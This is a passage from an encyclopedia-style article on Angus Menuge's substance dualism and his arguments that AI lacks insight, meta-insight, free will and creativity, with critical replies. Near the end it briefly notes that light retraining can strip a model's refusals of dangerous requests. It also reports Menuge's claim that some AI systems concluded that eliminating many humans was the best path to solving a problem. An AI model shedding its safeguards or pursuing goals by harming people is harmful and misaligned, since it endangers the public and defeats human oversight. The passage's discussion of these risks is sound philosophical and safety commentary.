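2. Abstract objects are outside space and time, so nothing physical can interact with them.
3. If the physical world is closed, all our concepts come from the brain's interactions with its physical surroundings.
4. Those interactions can't give us concepts of abstract objects, or explain why such concepts are so useful for learning about the world.
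5. So materialism can't account for this knowledge.

Menuge thinks we can understand such knowledge if both God and souls exist. He restated the part about logic in 2025, using the rule that from "if P then Q" and "P" we may infer "Q". A student sees only a finite number of examples but can come to understand that the rule must always hold. Experience can't establish this, because it can show only that something has always been so. According to Menuge, the soul sees the necessity through "a direct, non-sensory form of perception".

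Some materialists reject the first premise, denying that there are any abstract objects to know about. This position is respectable enough that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* describes numbers as abstract "if they exist". But anyone who holds it has to explain why arithmetic works so well.

A better answer is that we do have this knowledge, but it doesn't depend on contact with abstract objects. A child who learns to add one to any number can notice that she can always do it again, and she then has a concept of infinity without having encountered anything infinite. The logical rule can also be checked in a finite number of steps. P and Q can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. "If P then Q" and "P" are both true in only one of them, and Q is also true in that one. A brain seems capable of all this. Materialists and non-materialists alike still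 have to explain what makes logic necessary.

The soul doesn't obviously help explain how we interact with numbers, either. On Menuge's own view, it is in the body and thinks one thought after another, so it is in space and time. If being in space and time stops a brain from interacting with numbers, it should stop a soul too, and calling the soul's access "perception" doesn't explain how it works. Menuge can answer that God matches our concepts to the truth, but God could presumably do the same for creatures that had only brains.

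### *The Blackwell Companion to Substance Dualism*

Menuge's most important work as an editor is *The Blackwell Companion to Substance Dualism*, a 528-page volume that Wiley published in April 2018. His co-editors were Jonathan Loose, a British philosopher, and J. P. Moreland, a prominent American defender of the soul. In their introduction, they promise a "level playing ground of debate", and they pair many of the essays so that a physicalist answers a dualist, or the reverse. According to the Evangelical Philosophical Society (2018), the dualists include followers of Descartes, followers of Aquinas, and philosophers who think the soul emerges from the brain. Their opponents include animalists, who say that each of us is simply a human animal.

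Moreland and Bayne debate the unity of consciousness, and Gary Habermas and Michael Marsh debate the value of near-death experiences as evidence. In later chapters on Christian doctrine, Luke Van Horn and Trenton Merricks disagree about which view of human beings best fits the Incarnation, the belief that God became man in Jesus. Loose and Peter van Inwagen disagree about which view best fits the resurrection of the dead.

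Menuge's own chapter is "Why Reject Christian Physicalism?" Christian physicalists believe in God but not in the soul. One of the best known is Nancey Murphy, who argues that God created us as physical beings and that neuroscience explains minds better than dualism can. Jones and LaRock (2021) describe her view this way in *From Murphy's Christian Physicalism to Lowe's Dualism*, then defend dualism against her.

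Menuge had sketched his case in the Apologetics 315 interview, while preparing to debate another Christian physicalist, Kevin Corcoran. He said that denying the soul is hard to reconcile with some passages of Scripture, and that reasoning requires a soul. He also said that any Christian is already a dualist, because God is a purely spiritual being who thinks. This last point counts against Christians who find an immaterial thinker absurd, but it doesn't show that human beings have souls, since a Christian can believe that God is immaterial and that people are wholly physical. The resurrection is a harder problem for Christian physicalists. If a person is only a body, and the body has decayed, physicalists have to explain why the person God raises is the one who died and not a copy, whereas Menuge can say that the raised person has the same soul.

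*The Blackwell Companion to Substance Dualism* (Loose, Menuge and Moreland, 2018) had a good reception among specialists. An endorsement on the publisher's page calls it "by a long way, the best currently available anthology on dualism", but publishers choose their endorsements, so independent reviews count for more. Oldhoff's *Review of The Blackwell Companion to Substance Dualism* praised the "originality and metaphysical vigor" of essays in the first part and recommended the exchanges on unity and near-death experiences to readers who want less introductory material. Another review with the same title connected the book with a recent revival of interest in the soul among philosophers and theologians.

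Dualism is less marginal in philosophy than many outsiders assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2020 survey in which 22 percent of philosophers favoured it as a view of consciousness, making it the second most popular view. But that figure includes people who think consciousness is a non-physical property of the brain and don't believe in souls.

### *Minding the Brain* and the Walter Bradley Center

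Menuge edited *Minding the Brain: Models of the Mind, Information, and Empirical Science* with Brian Krouse and Robert J. Marks, and the Discovery Institute's own press published it in 2023. In Mind Matters' *Exploring the Mind-Brain Relationship and Challenging Materialism* (2023), he said that scientists often pick up materialism without noticing, and that the editors wanted to give its critics "a fair airing" and then present the alternatives. This plan differs from that of the Blackwell volume, in which physicalists could reply.

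The contributors come from several disciplines. Egnor and Bruce Gordon each wrote a chapter. Gordon defends idealism, the view that only minds and their ideas exist. Stewart Goetz and Charles Taliaferro wrote on the history of the soul, Loose on personal identity, Mihretu Guta on consciousness, and Robert Larmer against methodological naturalism.

Menuge's chapter presents the history of physicalism as a series of failures. In *Science Needs a Mind to Work* (2023), an extract from the chapter, Menuge argues that neuroscience has "implicitly dualist commitments", a point he credits to the philosopher Daniel Robinson. Scientists who look for the brain activity that accompanies pain must already know that pain exists, and they know it from what people feel and report, not from brain scans. Science also needs people to remain the same individuals over time. When François Englert and Peter Higgs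 won the Nobel Prize in 2013, everyone assumed that they were the same men who had predicted the Higgs boson nearly fifty years earlier. Menuge says physicalists find this assumption hard to justify, because the matter in a body is always changing.

He is right that neuroscientists depend on conscious experience, and this is a good argument against anyone who says science has shown that there is none, but it doesn't support dualism. People knew about lightning from seeing it long before they learned that it was an electrical discharge, and that didn't make it something separate from the discharge. Pain could likewise be a brain process that we first know by feeling it. A physicalist can say that Higgs was the same living organism throughout, with one continuous history, much as an oak is the same tree after replacing most of its matter.

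Extracts from the book appeared on Mind Matters News, a website and podcast of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The center, which Marks directs, is part of the Discovery Institute. It aims to explain the benefits and challenges of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the belief that human beings differ in kind from animals and machines. The center treats this belief, which Menuge argues for, as settled. *No Thinking Without a Thinker*, from Intelligent Design the Future, says that the Mind Matters News podcast seldom discusses intelligent design explicitly but often explores ideas central to it, such as the nature of intelligence and the origin of information.

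Menuge first appeared on the podcast as a guest. On 6 May 2021 the center released the first of three conversations in which Marks questioned him about the mind–body problem, theories of consciousness and the unity of the self, with some discussion of AI. He returned with his fellow editors in October 2023 for three episodes on *Minding the Brain*, and talked to Egnor about the same subject in the following weeks. He later became a co-host and has interviewed Larmer, Loose and Guta about their chapters in the book, with Marks except, apparently, for part of one series.

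## Writing on artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2026

Menuge's early research compared minds with machines. He returned to the comparison in a 2016 talk at the European Leadership Forum's conference (Evangelical Philosophical Society, 2017). In the talk's handout, *Artificial Intelligence and the Metaphysics of Mind*, he accepted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle many kinds of problem, would often be faster and more accurate than people. He called this "operational" intelligence, and thought that intrinsic intelligence also needs a subject who has goals and understands the problem. If intelligence means a subject's capacity to seek knowledge of the real world, he saw no reason to think the most sophisticated AGI "a substantial advance on a pocket calculator".

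That line has held up better than its wording suggests, because it didn't predict what computers would do. The drawback is that no achievement by a machine could count against it.

In 2021 Robert Marks asked Menuge whether dualism means that AI will never strictly duplicate human performance. According to the Walter Bradley Center's *Will AI Change — or Eliminate — the Mind-Body Problem?*, Menuge thought it did, although he expected AGI that could solve problems in new areas. In Mind Matters' *Can We Apply Tests for Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence?*, Marks asked how anyone could test a machine for consciousness. Menuge answered that each of us knows our own mind directly and credits other people with minds because they are like us in every other relevant respect, whereas robots are not. He said that a programmer can easily make a robot that says "ow" and pulls its hand away from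 heat, and that even if it did feel something, we might remain "permanently agnostic about it".

This caution suits language models, which have learned from so much human writing about pain that they can describe it convincingly whether or not they feel any. But by 2025 Menuge had moved from agnosticism to the view that there is "good reason to think that computational systems lack any kind of consciousness". His main reason was an argument he also makes about brains, that a collection of parts has no single subject. A materialist can give the same answer in both cases.

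### Anthropic mechanism and the five powers

In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, published in *Religions* on 22 December 2025, Menuge argues against what he calls anthropic mechanism, the thesis that everything about a human being has a mechanical explanation. (The term is unrelated to the AI company Anthropic.) He traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who described reasoning as "reckoning". The idea seemed implausible when each machine did only one job, as a sewing machine does. Then Alan Turing described an idealised computer that could do any task reducible to a list of instructions, which allowed philosophers to suggest that a person is such a computer made of living tissue.

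Menuge grants that language models have made the suggestion more tempting. He discusses a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers judged GPT-4 "strikingly close to human-level performance" in several fields, and he is impressed that it could write Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean play. But he argues that such models lack five powers:

1. Insight into truth is understanding why a statement is true, which is more than finding it.
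2. Meta-insight is seeing where instructions lead, for instance that they will go round for ever.
3. Free will is an active power to redirect one's own behaviour.
4. Access to necessary conceptual relations is seeing that something must be true, whatever experience has shown so far.
5. Non-combinatorial creativity is forming an idea that doesn't come from recombining existing ones.

He thinks these five powers are probably beyond every "adaptive physical system", a term that covers brains as well as computers. The argument for the soul depends on including brains, because if only language models lacked the powers, a materialist could say that brains are a better kind of machine.

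### Retraining a model and teaching a student

Menuge's test case for insight is modus ponens, the rule from his argument about knowledge of logic that lets us infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". He contrasts it with the fallacy of inferring "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q". If it rained, the grass is wet, but wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have left a sprinkler on.

A language model can learn modus ponens from examples, but Menuge argues that it gets the rule right by accident, like a stopped clock showing the correct time, because the same method applied to bad examples would have taught it a fallacy. He adds that a logic student who has followed the proof that modus ponens is sound will keep the rule through months of exposure to bad reasoning, whereas a model retrained on bad reasoning "will quickly abandon the rule". He takes this as convincing evidence that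 the model never understood the rule.

The clock comparison is wrong because a model's rules depend on the evidence in its training, much of which came from people who argue carefully, while a stopped clock doesn't respond to the time. A model trained on bad enough reasoning would learn bad logic, but so would a student with a bad enough teacher. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, so a model that commits the fallacy tends to score lower.

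Menuge cites no experiment for the claim about retraining, but it is plausible, because neural networks often lose old abilities when trained on new material. However, the model's case differs from the student's. Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, while the student only hears some bad arguments. Giving the model bad arguments in conversation is the closer comparison, because it doesn't change the weights. Current models usually resist when asked to accept the fallacy, and can give a counterexample and a truth table. People can also lose what they once understood when disease damages the brain, and nobody concludes that they never understood it.

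When asked on the 2026 podcast what would prove him wrong about insight, Menuge said that a system would have to find a rule by itself, establish to itself that the rule is true, and keep it even under retraining. In Intelligent Design the Future's transcript, he says a system that loses the rule is "at best living in the world of opinion, not knowledge". He deserves credit for naming a test, but its last part measures how firmly the system holds the rule, and fanatics also hold their beliefs firmly. An engineer could make a model pass that part by locking its weights, without improving its understanding.

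Menuge's remaining reason is that a model handles words as symbols without knowing what they refer to. He takes this from John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by matching symbols according to rules. The argument is serious, but it dates from 1980, and Menuge's point about retraining doesn't strengthen it.

### Infinite loops

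Menuge illustrates meta-insight with a joke from a colleague's index, where the entry for "Infinite loop" reads "see vicious circle" and the entry for "Vicious circle" reads "see infinite loop". A reader soon notices the loop and stops, but a computer given equivalent instructions continues until a user or the operating system ends the process.

The obvious reply is that a programmer can add an error-handler, a piece of code that detects loops. Menuge answers with a point from the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 article "Minds, Machines and Gödel". The argument runs roughly as follows:

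1. A machine is defined by its instructions, so adding instructions produces a different machine.
2. If machine M is stuck in a loop and an error-handler E gets it out, the machine that escaped is M + E, not M.
3. M + E may fall into a loop of its own, and needs another error-handler, which makes a third machine.
4. A person can notice a loop and leave it while remaining the same person.
5. So a person isn't a machine.

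Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Menuge sensibly doesn't base his argument on this result, because people can't always tell either. He gives the US tax code as an example of instructions too complicated for anyone to be sure about. His argument depends instead on the claim about identity.

That claim doesn't help him. Although M can't rescue itself, M + E can, without anyone adding anything while it runs. For example, a program can work out 1 ÷ 7 by long division and keep a list of the remainders. After six digits the remainder 1 recurs, and the program can stop and report that the decimal repeats. This check was part of the program from the start. Menuge could correctly say that the programmer supplied the insight, but that is a different objection from saying that the program has become another machine.

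Turing's own universal machine raises a further difficulty. It reads the instructions for other machines from a tape, as data, and can also write on the tape. It could therefore write and run a new error-handler without changing its defining instructions.

AI agents work somewhat similarly. An agent is a language model that takes a series of steps, using tools and reading the results. Its weights normally stay fixed during a task, but the record of what it has done keeps growing, and it reads that record before each step. If a command has failed three times, the agent can write that it is repeating itself and try something else, without new code. Agents don't do this reliably, and some repeat a failing command until they reach a limit a developer has set, which is the outside intervention Menuge describes.

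An attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 gives some indirect evidence against the picture of a system that must carry on with whatever it has started. Scientific American reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 subordinate agents vet its approaches. The people in charge did little more than encourage it, with advice such as "keep going", so they can hardly have told it when to give up on each idea. This wasn't a test of infinite loops, since trying one idea after another isn't going in a circle.

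On the podcast, Menuge said he would give up this argument if a machine showed on its own that it had recognised a loop and then broke out of it without added code. An agent that notes its own repetition and changes course meets the behavioural part of that description. Menuge would probably deny that it had recognised anything, because he thinks such recognition requires self-consciousness. But then his argument would no longer depend on the loop, and the dispute would again be about whether a physical thing can be conscious.

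### Attention and invention

Menuge's argument about free will has a similar gap. He says a computer's next state follows passively from its previous one, either by necessity or with fixed probabilities. But a guest at a noisy party, he argues, can choose to listen to one friend and ignore everyone else, and so can respond differently to the same sounds. A computer will also process the same sounds differently if its settings differ, and a guest who has just noticed a friend is not in the same state as before. To show an active power, an experiment would have to keep everything inside the guest the same, as well as the sounds, and none has done that.

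Menuge thinks the power to see necessary truths is "the biggest challenge to AI". He argues, as he did in his case for the soul, that experience can't show that anything must be so. Even a billion heads in a row wouldn't show that a coin must come up heads. When Marks asked about Euclid's axioms, Menuge conceded that the axiom about parallel lines was long thought self-evident but turned out not to hold in every kind of space. So if the soul perceives necessary truths directly, it can still be wrong about them. People therefore need proofs to check what seems obvious, and a computer can do that checking.

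Menuge admits that creativity is the hardest of the five to define. He uses Margaret Boden's distinction between combining existing ideas, exploring a known set of possibilities, and transforming the assumptions that define the set. He accepts that AI can do the first and at least some of the second, and gives AlphaFold2's success in predicting protein shapes as an example. His examples of transformation are Einstein, who gave up the assumption that space is flat, and Kurt Gödel, who showed that statements about arithmetic can be expressed within arithmetic.

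These are good examples, but others are weaker. Menuge says Leonardo da Vinci conceived a flying machine by reasoning that there were flying creatures and there were machines, so perhaps there could be flying machines, but this reasoning combines two existing ideas. Even Einstein relied on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had worked out in the nineteenth century. If only feats like Einstein's count, nearly everyone who has ever lived would fail the test, though Menuge believes they all have souls.

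His empirical evidence is "model collapse", the decline in quality when language models learn from their own output. He says that a model trained on data about English architecture produced nonsense about jackrabbits by the ninth generation. This slightly misdescribes the 2024 study by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia articles and then fine-tuned each new generation on text from the one before. The jackrabbits did appear, but the architecture came from a passage used as a prompt. The decline was much milder when the team kept a tenth of the original data. In later experiments, other researchers avoided collapse by adding the models' text to the human text instead of replacing the human text with it.

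Menuge's inference that AI needs regular supplies of good human material to stay coherent is too broad. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than the best existing chess program by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Model collapse is a danger when nothing separates good output from bad, but the rules of chess determine who has won, and a proof checker can test whether a mathematical proof is valid.

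### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same podcast, which Intelligent Design the Future carried on 2 September 2026, Marks, not Menuge, proposed a mathematical test for AI. He distinguished "horizontal" innovation, which combines known ideas, from a "vertical" kind that he regards as real creativity. He classed OpenAI's solution of a problem posed by Paul Erdős as horizontal because it used an area of mathematics that others hadn't tried. He said he would reassess his view of AI if it could solve a famous and well-studied problem such as the Riemann hypothesis without human intervention, but that this "isn't going to happen."

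The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and it tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, specialists certified the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

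Alpöge contributed a good deal. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. In the announcement, he says he had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and then guided the work to the right setting for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He singles out Claude's suggestion of how long to make a chain of constructions called theta lifts, on which the argument relies. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that the proof took extensive human guidance over months and that current AI could not have found it alone.

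So the proof doesn't pass Marks's test, which ruled out human help, but it undermines one of his reasons for confidence. He had said that AI got perfect scores in examinations because the answers were already in the material it had seen, and nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Other results in 2026 needed less help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Anthropic had Claude write a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The only mathematics people supplied was a one-line statement of the goal, though mathematicians already had a proof.

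Marks also said "without prompt", which seems too strict if it means that nobody may pose the problem, since people don't think less of a mathematician for working on a problem someone else suggested. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, another mathematician had suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, who used Claude to disprove it in July.

Menuge called Marks's distinction "a very fair way of putting it" but didn't promise to change his mind if AI solved such a problem. He said that AI can lay two things side by side and so help people recognise a truth that the AI itself doesn't recognise. He can therefore accept the proof and still deny that Claude understood it. But the Riemann proof doesn't fit his description very well, because people trusted the result because programs had checked it, rather than seeing for themselves that it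 was true. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians may accept the theorem well before any of them understands why it holds. This supports Menuge's distinction between finding a truth and having insight into it. It also shows that, even at the highest level of mathematics, a truth can be found without anyone having insight into the whole argument.

### Moral decisions and human control

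Menuge's practical worries about AI come from the same view of understanding. On the podcast he said he had just finished another paper, on morality. He doesn't think AI systems have a conscience or grasp why human beings are valuable, though developers can train them to follow rules that express that value. He warns that if they don't understand moral concepts, "sooner or later they may betray us". He borrows the phrase "agentic shift" from the critic Neil Postman to describe the habit of handing over decisions that belong to rational agents to something that can't bear the responsibility.

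His remedy is to keep a human in the loop. AI may search through large amounts of data, but a person must make the final decision when lives depend on it or the moral stakes are high. He adds that a doctor who relies on a system without asking whether anyone can explain its results doesn't escape blame by pointing to the manufacturer. A person who approves whatever the system recommends isn't really making the decision, so the doctor needs enough time and knowledge to disagree. That makes the rule hard to follow, because hospitals often buy such systems to save time.

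Menuge's argument about retraining works better here than as an argument about insight. When someone at one of his talks asked why AI systems can't follow Isaac Asimov's rules against harming people, he replied that further training can shift whatever rules a system has. Safety researchers know this problem well. A fairly small amount of extra training can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. This is a problem whether or not the model understood the rule.

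Menuge advises students to avoid courses that mainly train them in procedures, because machines can take those over, and wants education to concentrate on creativity, innovation and "wise moral stewardship". The advice is reasonable as a warning about jobs, but it is in some tension with his own example. In the 2025 paper, the logic student first learns to use modus ponens and may see why it works only later, by working through truth tables, so a school that dropped the procedures might also lose some of the insight.

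Menuge doesn't directly discuss the risk that AI could cause human extinction in either the 2025 paper or the 2026 podcast. The reading list for his 2016 talk includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about that risk, but the talk's outline doesn't discuss it. On the podcast, he said that some recent systems, which he didn't name, had "concluded that the best path is to eliminate a lot of human beings" while solving a problem. The host, Pat Flynn, said that if Menuge's arguments are sound, we needn't worry about a "self aware terminator".

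That doesn't follow from the arguments. Bostrom worries about what a very capable system might do in pursuit of a badly chosen goal, and such a system could do great harm without consciousness or free will in Menuge's sense. Menuge has accepted since 2016 that machines may outperform people at solving problems, and he gives even readers who agree with him about the soul no reason to think such machines are safe.
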